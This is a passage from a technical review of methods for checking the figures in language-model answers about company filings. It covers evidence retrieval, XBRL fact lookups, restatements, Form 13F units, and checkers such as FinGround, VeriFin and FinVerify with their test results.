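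After splitting the answer into claims, FinGround uses a trained model to pair each claim with a piece of evidence. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, then labels the claim as supported (accept), contradicted (reject) or unverifiable (abstain). If a claim involves a calculation, FinGround also picks one of 47 formula templates, recalculates the figure from table cells and allows a difference of 0.5%. It then searches again where necessary and rewrites the claims it did not accept.

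Guo and colleagues tested the full FinGround program on three sets of financial questions, including FinanceBench. On FinQA, another of the three sets, 18.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers were contradicted or unsupported. Giving GPT-4o FinGround's search results lowered that to 11.3%, and the full program lowered it to 3.6%. So better search accounts for nearly half of the improvement, and checking and rewriting account for the rest.

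The full program hardly changed the share of correct answers. With FinGround's search results, GPT-4o alone answered 75.8% of the FinQA questions correctly, compared with 75.1% for the full program. Removing an unsupported claim makes an answer safer, but it doesn't supply the correct figure. Claims marked as supported were accurate 94.7% of the time, which is more relevant for a checker that decides what to release.

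Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the program one at a time. When it treated all claims alike, the share of bad claims doubled to 7.2% on FinQA and rose from 4.9% to 11.7% on FinanceBench. The FinanceBench figures are less certain because the sample is small. Without the search for tables, the share rose from 3.8% to 10.6% on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text. A version that removed bad claims instead of rewriting them kept the same low rates but gave fewer correct answers. Six types worked better than three (91.4% against 87.1%), but ten brought no clear gain.

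These scores depend heavily on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It labelled the 3,200 examples used to train the checker and wrote many of the test answers (the older GPT-3.5 wrote the others). Guo and colleagues are inconsistent about who labelled the test claims. They say three financial experts did, but later describe 91.4% as the score against GPT-4o's labels. On 200 examples that experts labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the checker scored 90.8%, so it does not seem to have merely learned GPT-4o's quirks. It scored about 88% on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has shown how it performs on answers from the models of late 2026.

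A more practical weakness is that FinGround misses small errors. On 50 claims with a false value within 5% of the true one, it caught only 71.4%. An error of 5% in Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 would be about $3 billion. Code can easily tell two such numbers apart once it has found the right cell, but FinGround uses trained models to match claims to evidence and judge them, and these models can mistake a nearly correct number for a match. Adding numerical thresholds raised the catch rate to 89% but also raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. Cautious wording such as "approximately" already caused about half of the false alarms, and another 31% came from restated figures, where a company has revised a number and both versions remain on file.

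### When the search finds the wrong passage

All of these checks compare an answer with the retrieved evidence, so they can miss errors in the retrieval itself. If the search returns another company's income statement and the model copies a figure from it accurately, the check will find that figure where the answer says it is.

This mistake is easy to make with filings, because companies follow the same templates and repeat much of their wording every year. Choe, Kim and Jung (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* that the 2023 annual reports of Amazon, Meta and Walmart contain almost identical tables with different numbers. They built a test called LOFin, with 145,897 filings to search. In their main experiment, a standard search by embeddings found 35% of the pages needed. GPT-4o answered 29% of the questions correctly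 from those results, and 66% when given exactly the right pages.

One of their examples asks how much Adobe's operating income changed from fiscal 2015 to fiscal 2016. The first search returned the income statement from the 2015 report, which shows $903 million for 2015 and $413 million for 2014. A model that relied on this page could report a rise of 119%, and a checker would find both inputs and confirm the division. The 2016 report gives $1,494 million for that year, so the actual rise was 65%. (Choe and colleagues print 46% as the correct answer, which does not follow from these figures.)

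Choe and colleagues reduce such errors by searching in two stages. Their system first selects filings using a summary of the cover page, which gives the company, report type and fiscal period, and then searches for passages inside those filings. Next, a language model checks whether the passages are enough to answer the question. In the Adobe case, this check showed that 2016 was missing, so the system searched again. The system found 45% of the needed pages and raised accuracy to 42%.

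Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in *FinRank*. They wrote 1,185 questions about the filings of 22 companies and paired them with misleading passages from other sections, other periods and similar companies. Search models picked the right passage over a misleading one 13 to 20.5 percentage points less often than over a random one. Even a search model with 7 billion parameters placed only 44.8% of the relevant passages in its top ten results.

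The failure also occurs in complete systems with a checker at the end. The prototype in *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) computes every number in code and rejects any answer containing a number that isn't in its notes. Asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, it gave figures for AMD, a rival chipmaker, under NVIDIA's name. It did the same for Alphabet. An unfinished part of the system was still reading a sample file about AMD, and the checker passed both answers because it never tested whether a note belonged to the company in the question.

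In an experiment, Rajpurohit and colleagues altered one figure in the evidence that a model received. A check against that same evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors from Mistral-7B, a small model, while a check against the original passage caught 77%. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-8B, the shares were 68% and 90%. Asking the model several times did not expose the errors, because its answers agreed about as often as before the alteration, even though all of them were now wrong. A checker should therefore fetch the passage again from the filing, in case the system extracted or stored it incorrectly.

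Fetching the passage again does not help when it comes from the wrong company's filing. To catch that error, the checker has to compare the company and period in the question with those on the filing's cover page before it looks at any figures. This check would have stopped the AMD figures, but it would not stop a figure copied from the wrong column of the right report. The checker should also abstain if it finds no evidence for an input, as FinGround does. Even so, in a trial with analysts, more than half of the errors FinGround missed involved calculations whose inputs were outside the retrieved passages.

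## Comparing the answer with tagged data and other filings

A checker can use XBRL facts to verify a figure without relying on the passages the search returned. It looks up the filed value for the company, item and period, and compares it with the claim.

The website of the brokerage Webull has a summary of Compass Diversified's 2024 annual report with errors that this comparison would catch. The summary, which reads like the output of a language model, gives net sales of $1.44 billion and net income of $143.1 million. The report gave $2,198.2 million and $47.3 million, according to a table that Compass Diversified (2025) published later. The summary also reports that cash rose to $444.1 million, but it fell from $446.7 million to $59.7 million. The $1.44 billion probably comes from the filing's cover page, which lists the market value of the company's publicly held shares as $1,442,225,119.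 If so, a search of the filing for that number would have wrongly confirmed the sales figure, while a lookup of the revenue tag would have caught the error.

### The lookup, step by step

Suppose an answer says that Alder Pumps spent $40 million on research and development in 2025.

1. Find the company's Central Index Key, the number that identifies each filer. The SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data* explains that the SEC never reuses a key, but that one key can have several names if the company has changed its name. The key is therefore safer to match on than the name.
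2. Map the wording to a tag, here `us-gaap:ResearchAndDevelopmentExpense`.
3. Choose the period and scope: 1 January to 31 December 2025, for the whole company.
4. Convert both figures to the same unit, as in a passage check. The currency needs checking too, because some companies report the same item in both US and Canadian dollars.
5. Compare the two values within the tolerance.

The second step is the hardest, because companies and analysts use many names for the same item. The checking program VeriFin first looks for the item in the company's own calculation relationships, then in a hand-built list of 126 financial concepts. If both fail, it looks for tags whose labels contain every word in the filing's row label and picks the one with the fewest extra words. Word matching is risky when tags have similar names. For example, the two ExxonMobil debt figures that Claude and GPT confused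 have separate tags.

VeriFin's results suggest that how often it can reach a decision depends heavily on the mapping. On 600 questions built from companies' own calculation relationships, it reached a decision on at least 97% of answers from each of six models. That share ranged from 49% to 82% on 67 FinanceBench questions, and from 62% to 80% on 403 questions from another public test, even though Hall and colleagues had chosen only questions with matching XBRL data. Some abstentions had causes such as a missing formula, but in several cases the value was in the filing and VeriFin could not connect it to the item in the question.

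### Periods and fiscal calendars

Companies end their fiscal years on different dates, which makes the period easy to get wrong. Apple's fiscal 2023 ended on 30 September 2023, Microsoft's on 30 June and Tesla's on 31 December. An answer that compares fiscal 2023 figures for all three therefore uses years with end dates as much as six months apart.

The SEC's frames service collects one item for all companies over roughly the same calendar period. For annual figures, it accepts any duration within 30 days of 365 and picks the dates that fit best. This helps with comparing many companies, but checking a claim about one company requires that company's exact dates. NumTrace, the study of right-number, wrong-account errors, counts two periods as a match only if they are equal on the company's own calendar.

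A checker has to match both the start date and the end date of a figure. A 10-Q for the third quarter can show revenue for three months and for nine months under the same tag and with the same end date, so only the start date distinguishes them. The checker can also pick the wrong period, as when VeriFin rejected a correct answer about fiscal 2025 because it had looked up the facts for 2026.

Companies file no 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so the checker usually has to subtract the first nine months from the full year. Of the 420 figures from ordinary statements in NumTrace, 314 were available as reported values and 104 had to be derived. The answering models also did worse on fourth-quarter questions. DeepSeek's claims referred to the right thing 80.3% of the time on these questions, compared with 98.1% on earnings per share.

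### A documented pipeline

FinGPT, an open-source project for language models in finance, has built a tag lookup into its search agent, Agentic FinSearch. The agent's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* describes three stages. The first turns a claim into six fields: company, item, period, unit, context (such as a segment) and value. To fill in the item, the pipeline searches the 2026 US dictionary of tags and picks a tag from the results, so it can't invent one but can choose the wrong one. The second stage fetches the filed value and the filing's number and date, and the third compares the filed value with the claimed value.

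The result is one of four verdicts. "Verified" is an accept and "Mismatch" is a reject. "Skipped" means that the pipeline could not find the tag, the filing or a compatible unit, and "Not Applicable" means that the measure does not exist for that company. For example, many banks do not separate current from non-current assets, so they have no current ratio. The last two verdicts are both abstentions, but more data might resolve only a skipped claim.

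The agent registers its claims as it answers. When the user presses a button, plain code checks those claims without a second language model. Any figure the agent fails to register therefore goes unchecked.

The tolerance is 0.01% of the filed value or 0.005, whichever is larger. This is too strict for rounded figures in prose. Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 were $62,151 million, so the rule would allow a difference of about $6 million and reject "$62.2 billion", which is correctly rounded. Zhu and colleagues' rule would accept that answer because it allows half a unit in the last digit of the claim, which is $50 million here. It allows double that if the answer says "about".

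The working version is much narrower than the design. It covers one annual filing each from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla and checks only three relationships: the balance sheet identity, gross margin and the current ratio. It marks claims about any other company or year as "Skipped". The developers plan to cover all companies that file with the SEC and aim for a verdict on at least 80% of claims in a 24-question test. Any verdict counts towards that target, so reaching it would not show that the verdicts are correct.

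### What the SEC's service leaves out

A checker with wider coverage can use the SEC's free Company Facts service, which returns a company's tagged figures from all its filings in one download. New data usually appears within a minute of a filing.

The service's two gaps, segment figures and company-specific tags, can lead to false rejects as well as abstentions. Suppose an answer correctly gives Alder's revenue from pumps as $320 million. Company Facts omits that figure because it has a segment label, but includes total revenue of $500 million. A checker that ignores the words "from pumps" will compare 320 with 500 and reject the answer. It should either abstain or read the tags in the filing itself, which include the segment figures.

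Company-specific tags are also common. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a staff analysis of these tags, notes that they can make companies' figures harder to compare. XBRL US (2025) reports that such tags made up 17% of all tags in 2024, down from 18% the year before. They are probably less common among the figures people ask about, since revenue, net income and total assets all have standard tags.

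A company may have disclosed a figure even if a checker finds no tagged value for it. Zhu and colleagues looked for 36 figures on companies' deferred-pay liabilities and life insurance policies, and their rules found a tagged value for only 10. They treated the other 26 as not found, because the filings might still contain those figures in another form. A checker should likewise abstain when it finds no tagged value.

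Coverage is less complete for companies outside the United States. The service includes foreign companies that file annual reports with the SEC on Forms 20-F or 40-F. Many of them use international accounting standards, which have their own dictionary of tags, so the checker needs a second set of mappings. The service leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC. Some of these, including some UK companies, publish tagged accounts in their home countries, but the checker has to get those accounts from another source.

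### When one year has two values

A company may later restate the figures in a filing, usually by filing an amended report called a 10-K/A. *Financial Statement and Audit Quality* (2025), citing the US audit regulator, puts the rate of restatements that correct material errors at about 3% a year between 2005 and 2024, which excludes errors that nobody found.

Compass, for example, made a large correction to its 2024 results. edgar.tools' *Compass Diversified Holdings* dates the original annual report, which gave net revenues of $2,198.2 million, to 27 February 2025. Compass then discovered fraud by the former chief executive of its jewellery subsidiary, Lugano, which had recorded invalid transactions as revenue. On 8 December 2025 it filed a 10-K/A that lowered 2024 revenue to $1,788.0 million and changed net income of $47.3 million to a loss of $322.8 million.

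Both revenue figures are in official filings, and each is the right answer to a different question.

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What 2024 revenue did Compass first report? | $2,198.2 million | 10-K, 27 February 2025 |
| What was its 2024 revenue? | $1,788.0 million, with a note that this is restated | 10-K/A, 8 December 2025 |
| How much did the restatement remove from 2024 revenue? | $410.2 million | 10-K/A, 8 December 2025 |
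| How did revenue change from 2024 to 2025? | Up 4.8%, from $1,788.0 million to $1,873.6 million | 2025 results, with restated 2024 figures |

For a change over time, the checker should take both years from the same filing wherever possible. SGI News' *Compass Diversified Sports Brands Close Tumultuous Year* (2026) gives 2025 sales of $1,873.6 million. If a model compares that with the original figure for 2024, revenue appears to have fallen by 14.8%. Each input is in a filing and the arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading because the two years are on different bases.

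The restatement also cut 2023 revenue by $275.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Compass Diversified Completes Restatement of Financials* (2025). That lowers 2024 growth from 11.9% to 5.8%.

A restatement can move an amount from one line to another. On the corrected accounts, Compass would have broken the terms of its loans, so it reclassified $1,759.3 million of long-term debt as due within a year. This raised debt due within a year from $15.0 million to $1,774.3 million but left the total of the two lines unchanged. An answer based on the original accounts would therefore still be correct about total long-term borrowing on these lines, but wrong about how much was due within a year.

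The checker needs a date to choose between versions. Zhu and colleagues used only facts filed by 2 October 2026. A live checker can likewise take the latest value filed by the date in the question, or by today's date if the question has none. Company Facts works for this because it returns every disclosure of an item. Frames keeps only the last one filed, so a checker using it would wrongly reject an answer about what Compass first reported. Outside websites can mix the versions. For example, the edgar.tools page has a business summary from the February 2025 filing above a table with restated 2024 figures.

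Companies can also change prior-year figures without having made an error. If Alder sold its servicing business in 2026, its next report might show 2025 revenue as $320 million instead of $500 million, with the rest under discontinued operations. NumTrace leaves out the harder cases by excluding quarters with restated earnings per share, so its good results on that item provide little evidence about performance on restated figures.

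### Earnings releases and adjusted measures

Companies often announce results in an earnings release before they file the 10-K. The release may contain the same statements, but the annual accounts in the 10-K are audited. If the two differ, the checker should report the difference and use the 10-K for questions about the filed accounts.

A more common problem is that releases emphasize adjusted (non-GAAP) figures. Compass Diversified reports "Net Revenues (excluding Lugano)" alongside ordinary net revenues. Quartr's *Compass Diversified (CODI) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives 2025 revenue growth as 4.8% on the ordinary measure and 3.9% on the adjusted one. An answer about Compass's growth could use either figure, but only the first would match growth calculated from the standard revenue tag.

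For an adjusted figure, the checker should find the company's definition and the table that reconciles the figure to the nearest standard one, and should not substitute the standard figure. Sometimes there is no such table. In December 2025 Compass forecast "Subsidiary Adjusted EBITDA", a measure of its subsidiaries' earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, at $330 million to $360 million for the year. Compass gave no reconciliation, relying on an exception for forecasts that would take unreasonable effort to reconcile. A checker can confirm that an answer repeats this forecast correctly, but cannot derive it from standard items.

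### Thousands and dollars on Form 13F

Company Facts does not cover Form 13F, so a checker has to read those reports directly and apply the form's own rules. For example, the unit for reported values changed from thousands of dollars to whole dollars on 3 January 2023. The filing date determines which unit applies, whatever quarter the report covers, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F*.

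For example, if a manager filed its report for March 2022 on time and amended it in 2023, the original is in thousands of dollars and the amendment is in dollars. If the amendment only adds missing holdings, the checker has to convert the original values before adding the two together. The SEC's guidance on corrections still uses the old rule's wording and describes the total value as "in thousands".

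Some managers also seem to have used the wrong unit. In 13 cases, each covering one manager in one quarter, Zhu and colleagues found that the official unit conflicted with the share prices implied by the report. Dividing a holding's value by its number of shares shows which unit is plausible. For example, Jefferies reported 781,593 Alphabet shares with a value of 245,263,869 at the end of 2025, which is about $314 a share if the value is in dollars and about $314,000 if it is in thousands. Zhu and colleagues followed the official rule in all 13 cases, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a live checker should abstain when the rule and the price disagree.

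The change still leads models to make errors. On 40 questions comparing the quarters before and after it, 97.8% of GPT-6 Astra's claims referred to the right thing, compared with 92.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 79.3% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

### Before calling a mismatch an error

Because so many differences have ordinary explanations, a checker should test four of them before it reports a wrong figure.

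1. Period: look up the same item for the neighbouring years and quarters, and for the year to date.
2. Scale: divide one figure by the other. A ratio close to 1,000 or 1,000,000 suggests a unit mistake, and a ratio of −1 suggests a sign mistake.
3. Definition: compare the claim with related items. For 2025, SGI News gives Compass's loss as $296.6 million and Quartr gives $293.7 million. The first covers continuing operations only, and the second is the total net loss.
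4. Restatement: look for an amended filing, and for a different figure in the next year's report.

Explaining why an answer differs from the tagged data does not make the answer right. If someone asks for Microsoft's debt at year-end and the answer matches the first-quarter figure, the checker should still reject it, but it can give the reason. It should accept the answer only if its own mistake caused the mismatch, such as looking up the wrong fiscal year. If the question allows two readings, as with "loss" in the third step, the checker should abstain and show both figures. If nothing explains the mismatch, it should reject the answer if the tag and period are certain, and otherwise abstain.

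The checker should also keep the list of alternatives short, because with enough periods, units and related items to try, almost any wrong figure will match something. The page-search study described earlier had the same problem when it did not count a figure as an error if simple arithmetic could produce it.

### What agreement shows

A match between an answer and an XBRL fact is good evidence that the model read the filing correctly, but not that the company reported truthfully. In an inline XBRL filing, the tag is attached to the number printed on the page, so it doesn't independently confirm that number. Earnings releases, news reports and data services usually take their figures from the same company accounts, so agreement among them adds little evidence that the figures are true.

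The original Compass accounts show this limit. Between February and December 2025, a checker would have accepted revenue of $2,198.2 million for 2024 because that was the filed figure, and the false balance sheet balanced. Only evidence from outside the company's accounts could have exposed the fraud, such as records from the customers who had supposedly bought the jewellery. The price test on Form 13F is a small example of a more independent check, because the market, not the manager, sets the share price.

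The tags themselves can be wrong. Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* lists choosing the wrong tag first and using a company-specific tag where a standard one exists second. The SEC has published a notice about errors in tagging public float, the cover-page figure that probably appeared as "net sales" in the Webull summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly broad tags may have affected some of their reference answers.

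None of these sources gives an error rate. Whitehouse (2016) reports that companies made 64% fewer tagging errors in the first quarter of 2016 than a year earlier, according to an industry data-quality committee. That figure is a decade old and does not show what share of tags was wrong in either year.

*XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo) describes a study that tested how well AI reads tagged data, using 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The error rate was lower with XBRL than with plain text or web pages, but was still 9.19%. This is one reason to let code retrieve and compare the facts once the checker has chosen the tag and period.

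Comparing a tagged value with the printed figure can reveal some tagging errors. If Alder's income statement shows 40 in a table headed "in millions" and the XBRL fact is 40,000, the tag probably has the wrong scale. The checker should then abstain and show a person both figures. If the company put the right value under the wrong tag, the two figures will agree, so the checker has to compare the tag's definition with the row label to find the mistake.

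## Recomputing the answer from filed figures

A lookup can check only the figures that a company has filed. No tag in Alder Pumps's 10-K holds its operating margin or return on assets, so a checker has to calculate these itself. Choosing the inputs and the formula is harder than the arithmetic, because copying either from the answer would also copy any mistakes in it.

### Why rerunning the model's calculation is weak

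A model was asked for Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025 and answered $8,946 million. Guan and colleagues use this answer to show how their checking program, FinVerify, works. The program reconstructed the figure as the sum of four balance sheet items, in millions of dollars: cash of 3,225, short-term investments of 1,656, receivables of 1,963 and prepaid expenses of 2,102. All four are in the filing and add up to 8,946, so a checker that reran this sum would accept the answer. But the company's own calculation relationship has a fifth component, inventory of 4,804, which brings the total to 13,750.

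Mistakes like this seem to be far more common than arithmetic errors, which caused only two of the 190 wrong answers that Guan and colleagues studied. In the NumTrace tests, rerunning the calculations would have accepted all 179 claims that had correct arithmetic but a wrong result ("result mismatches").

A recent contest points the same way. In one task of the FinReason Cup 2026, systems had to give two values for each of 680 cases: the figure a company had tagged, and the figure its accounting relationships implied. If only the second was wrong, the scorers recorded a calculation error. The two joint winners made 12 and 13 of these. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, shows that at least 11 and 12 of them fell on cases where the second value is simply the first with its sign reversed. Those cases required no addition, so the systems must have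 picked the wrong fact or the wrong method. (The argument assumes that the unpublished test answers follow the pattern of the practice set, where the sign reversal held in all 110 such cases.)

### Inputs and formula from independent sources

VeriFin, the program by Hall and colleagues, avoids the problem by working out the expected answer separately. A language model reads the question and the retrieved evidence, then drafts a plan listing the items, period, unit and formula the question calls for. Code then matches each item to an XBRL fact with the right period and unit. If the match comes from the company's calculation relationships or from VeriFin's list of concepts, the filed value replaces the number the model read. VeriFin abstains if it cannot find every input.

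The formula matters as much as the inputs. Alder's return on assets for 2025 is 45 / 330 = 13.6% if the analyst divides net income by year-end assets, and 45 / 315 = 14.3% with the average of the opening and closing balances. Analysts use both. VeriFin therefore accepts a formula only from one of four sources, in this order:

1. a calculation that the question spells out
2. the company's calculation relationships
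3. a registry of standard definitions, compiled from the CFA Institute's course materials for financial analysts
4. a definition in the text of the filing

VeriFin looks for a formula first in the question, then in its registry, and then in the filing's text. It abstains if none of them gives a complete and unambiguous formula. Putting the question first makes sense, and FinVerify does the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question that defines a ratio as 2019 revenue divided by average property, plant and equipment. The checker should use that average even if its registry has a more general formula with total assets. Ranking the registry above the filing's text is harder to defend, because companies define measures such as free cash flow in their own ways, and a standard formula could replace the definition the company used.

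A filing may also leave the inputs or the formula unclear. Beskorovainyi entered the contest with a program that uses no language model, and found that one item can have several sets of components in different parts of a filing. The program picks the set with the most reported components, a rule of thumb. In 31 of the 680 development cases, the program also found between 2 and 23 tagged facts that matched the item and period, and nothing in the question identified the right one. A checker should abstain when it can't determine which fact to use.

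The plan is still a weak point because a language model writes it. If the planner misreads the year, VeriFin will usually reject a correct answer. If the answering model also misreads the year in the same way, the filed facts will support the wrong answer and VeriFin will accept it.

### The test in symbols

Once it has the inputs and the formula, VeriFin checks whether three conditions can hold together:

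$$\Phi = \bigwedge_i (x_i = m_i) \;\wedge\; (\hat{v} = f(x)) \;\wedge\; (|\hat{v} - v| \le \tau).$$

The first condition sets each input $x_i$ equal to its filed value $m_i$. The second defines the expected answer $\hat{v}$ as the formula $f$ applied to those inputs. The third requires the model's answer $v$ to lie within the tolerance $\tau$ of the expected answer. The symbol ∧ means "and".

VeriFin passes the conditions to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once. If they can, VeriFin accepts the answer; otherwise, it rejects the answer. Z3 takes about 5 milliseconds, but the full check takes 3 to 9 seconds because it also includes four to six calls to a language model.

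Ordinary code could make the same comparison for a simple sum, and FinVerify's tests on company totals used it. Z3 is also meant to help diagnose the error, because it can list a set of conditions that conflict. With one sum, however, that set always contains every condition. If Z3 dropped any single input, that input could take whatever value made the answer fit, and the conflict would disappear. In the Texas Instruments example, Z3 listed all seven conditions (five inputs, the formula and the answer). The missing inventory was identifiable from the difference between the two totals, 13,750 − 8,946 = 4,804.

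### Apple's operating expenses

Suppose someone asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025) lists research and development of $34,550 million and selling, general and administrative costs of $27,601 million, so the expected answer is

$$34{,}550 + 27{,}601 = 62{,}151.$$

The operating expenses figure of $62,151 million agrees with the lines above and below it in Apple's filing. Subtracting it from the gross margin of $195,201 million gives $133,050 million, the operating income that Apple reports. Because the filing gives these figures to the nearest million, VeriFin's tolerance is $0.5 million.

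| Answer | Difference from $62,151 million | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $62,151 million | 0 | Accept |
| $57,467 million | $4,684 million | Reject: this is the 2024 figure |
| $62.151 million | $62,089 million | Reject: the scale is wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
| $62.2 billion | $49 million | Reject, although the rounding is correct |

The 2024 figure is the sum of 31,370 and 26,097, so it would pass a check that only reran the model's own arithmetic. The last row is a false reject of the kind that Agentic FinSearch's strict tolerance would cause. Hall and colleagues' main test mostly avoids such rejects by asking for answers to the nearest million.

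A lookup would have answered this question, because Apple files the total. Recomputing is necessary if someone asks for operating expenses as a share of sales to one decimal place. The filing shows only "15%", while 62,151 / 416,161 gives 14.9%.

### A minus sign that goes missing

A correct answer can fail the check two lines further down the same statement. Apple reports "Other income/(expense), net" of (321) for 2025, 269 for 2024 and (565) for 2023, where brackets mean a net expense. Hall and colleagues reproduce these figures without the brackets, as 321, 269 and 565. A checker that added their 321 to operating income would calculate pretax income as 133,050 + 321 = 133,371 and reject the correct figure, 132,729.

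Always subtracting the line would not fix this, because the amount can be positive. It was positive for Apple in 2024, and 123,216 + 269 gives the reported 123,485. The checker has to keep the sign with the number. VeriFin takes its inputs from tagged facts, which should avoid the problem if the company tagged the line correctly.

Tagged values follow a different sign convention from printed ones. XBRL International's *Positive and negative values* explains that the sign of a tagged value depends on what the item means. An interest expense printed as (437) should be tagged as 437, and the calculation relationship gives it a weight of −1 so that it is subtracted. In another example, sales are 12,725 and cost of sales is 10,522, so the gross margin is 2,203. If the company wrongly tags the cost as −10,522, the formula subtracts a negative number and gives 23,247. The SEC (2011) described wrongly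 negative values as one of the most common filing errors, though that was early in the use of XBRL.

A sign error is often recognizable because it makes the result off by exactly twice one of the inputs. In the Apple example, the difference is 133,371 − 132,729 = 642, or 2 × 321. When this pattern appears, a checker should abstain and show both calculations.

The direction of change stated in an answer also needs to be checked. Zhu and colleagues examined 350 claims in the NumTrace tests that gave the right digits for a change and stated a direction, and found that 20 contradicted the sign of the reference answer.

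### How VeriFin performed

Hall and colleagues built a test set called XBRLFiling from 86 annual reports by 28 US companies. They hid totals that the companies had declared as sums, such as operating expenses or current assets. The components stayed visible in the statement, as did the totals for the two previous years, so the nearest figure was a plausible wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 resulting questions and got 92 wrong. Several checkers then judged its answers.

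An LLM judge that received the correct formula and the filed inputs still accepted 75 of the 92 wrong answers. Another checker, which had a model write a short Python program to calculate the expected figure, accepted six. VeriFin accepted none, though with only 92 errors tested, it could still have a small false accept rate. The Python method allowed a difference of 1%, or $622 million on Apple's operating expenses, and this looser tolerance may explain part of the gap between it and VeriFin.

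VeriFin also rejected 46 correct answers from Haiku and abstained on seven questions. Hall and colleagues repeated the test with answers from five other models, and VeriFin again accepted no wrong answers. The table shows what it rejected.

| Answering model | Accepted, all correct | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
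| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 482 | 73 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 460 | 50 | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B | 245 | 286 | 69 | 19% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 436 | 107 | 49 | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 92 | 46 | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 3 | 37 | 93% |

The last row matters most for anyone using a current model. VeriFin caught all three of GPT-5.5's wrong answers but also rejected 37 correct ones, so only about one in 13 of its 40 rejections caught a real error. VeriFin rejects a fairly steady number of correct answers, so the share of its rejections that catch real errors falls as the answering model improves.

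The questions also suit VeriFin unusually well. Each comes from a calculation relationship, one of the sources VeriFin uses for its formulas, so the right formula is always available. The test shows whether VeriFin can find the facts and apply that formula, but it gives little evidence of how well VeriFin handles questions where it has to work out what the analyst means.

FinanceBench is a better test of that, because its questions do not come from calculation relationships. Of Haiku's answers to 67 numerical questions, VeriFin accepted 28, all of them correct. It rejected 26, of which 17 were wrong and 9 were correct, and abstained on the other 13, four of which contained no figure to check. It therefore released 42% of the answers, compared with 76% on XBRLFiling.

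### Sending a rejected answer back

A model can try again after its answer is rejected. Hall and colleagues compared a generic message, which told the model only that its answer was wrong, with guided feedback, which gave the filed values, the formula and the part of the claim that conflicted with them. A new answer counted as repaired only if it passed VeriFin's check and matched the reference answer.

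| Model repairing its answers to XBRLFiling | Generic message | Guided, one attempt | Guided, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 15 of 230 (6.5%) | 107 of 231 (46.3%) | 113 of 237 (47.7%) |
| Fin-o1-8B | 29 of 111 (26.1%) | 61 of 107 (57.0%) | 79 of 113 (69.9%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 39 (23.1%) | 17 of 42 (40.5%) | 25 of 45 (55.6%) |

Guidance clearly helped on these questions. The gain was smaller on FinanceBench, where the three models repaired none of 38 answers after a generic message and 7 of 38 after one guided attempt. Qwen3-30B made six of those seven repairs. The numbers of answers differ slightly between columns because Hall and colleagues ran each condition separately. The Haiku samples are also less than half the size of the main test's set of 92 errors.

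Guided repair failed surprisingly often, given that the feedback contained everything needed to calculate the expected answer. If the filed values and formula can be trusted, a system could print the calculated result and skip the repair.

Hall and colleagues tried repair only on wrong answers, but a live checker would also send back correct answers that it had rejected by mistake, because it cannot tell the two apart. If a missing sign had made the checker compute 133,371 for Apple's pretax income, the feedback would push the model away from the correct 132,729, and the checker would then accept the new, wrong answer. The published repair rates do not measure how often guided repair would turn a false reject into a false accept in this way.

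### FinVerify's five protocols

FinVerify combines this kind of recomputation with checks on dates, sources and definitions. Guan and colleagues sort the checks into five groups, which they call protocols.

| Protocol | What it checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | Whether each cited document was public by the date in the question | The question sets a date |
| Source fidelity | Whether the inputs appear in the evidence and agree with XBRL facts | Always, for a numerical claim |
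| Comparability | Whether the inputs share a period, unit, company and accounting basis, and the answer uses the requested unit | The answer combines comparable inputs, or the question names a unit |
| Accounting integrity | Whether the calculation is right and agrees with the company's calculation relationships | The answer contains a calculation, or the company declares one |
| Financial-model fidelity | Whether the answer uses the right definition of the measure | The question or a registry defines the measure |

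A language model extracts the figures and their context, and fixed rules determine which protocols apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if every applicable protocol passes, rejects it if any protocol finds a violation, and abstains if a protocol has too little evidence to give a result. It therefore does not accept an answer with correct arithmetic if the source came out after the date in the question.

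Its numerical test resembles VeriFin's but is looser in two ways. First, it allows the answer to differ from the expected value by a factor of 100, so that 0.14 can match 14%. This would also pass a dollar figure 100 times too large unless another protocol caught it. Second, only formulas from calculation relationships always use filed values as inputs. For formulas from the question or the registry, the test uses the answer's own inputs, and the source protocol separately checks whether the evidence contains them. An answer that applies the right formula to the wrong item can therefore pass.

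Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers and compared it with an LLM judge. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Answer set | Answers | Share correct with no check | FinVerify: precision of accepted answers | FinVerify: correct answers rejected | Judge: precision of accepted answers | Judge: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers | 357 | 46.8% | 76.7% | 65 | 56.4% | 12 |
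| FinQA | 600 | 83.9% | 89.0% | 46 | 85.2% | 333 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 13 | 93.1% | 338 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 67.2% | 87.9% | 6 | 69.7% | 22 |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 83.9% | 99.8% | 17 | 98.4% | 247 |

(The "no check" column leaves out answers that contained no figure.)

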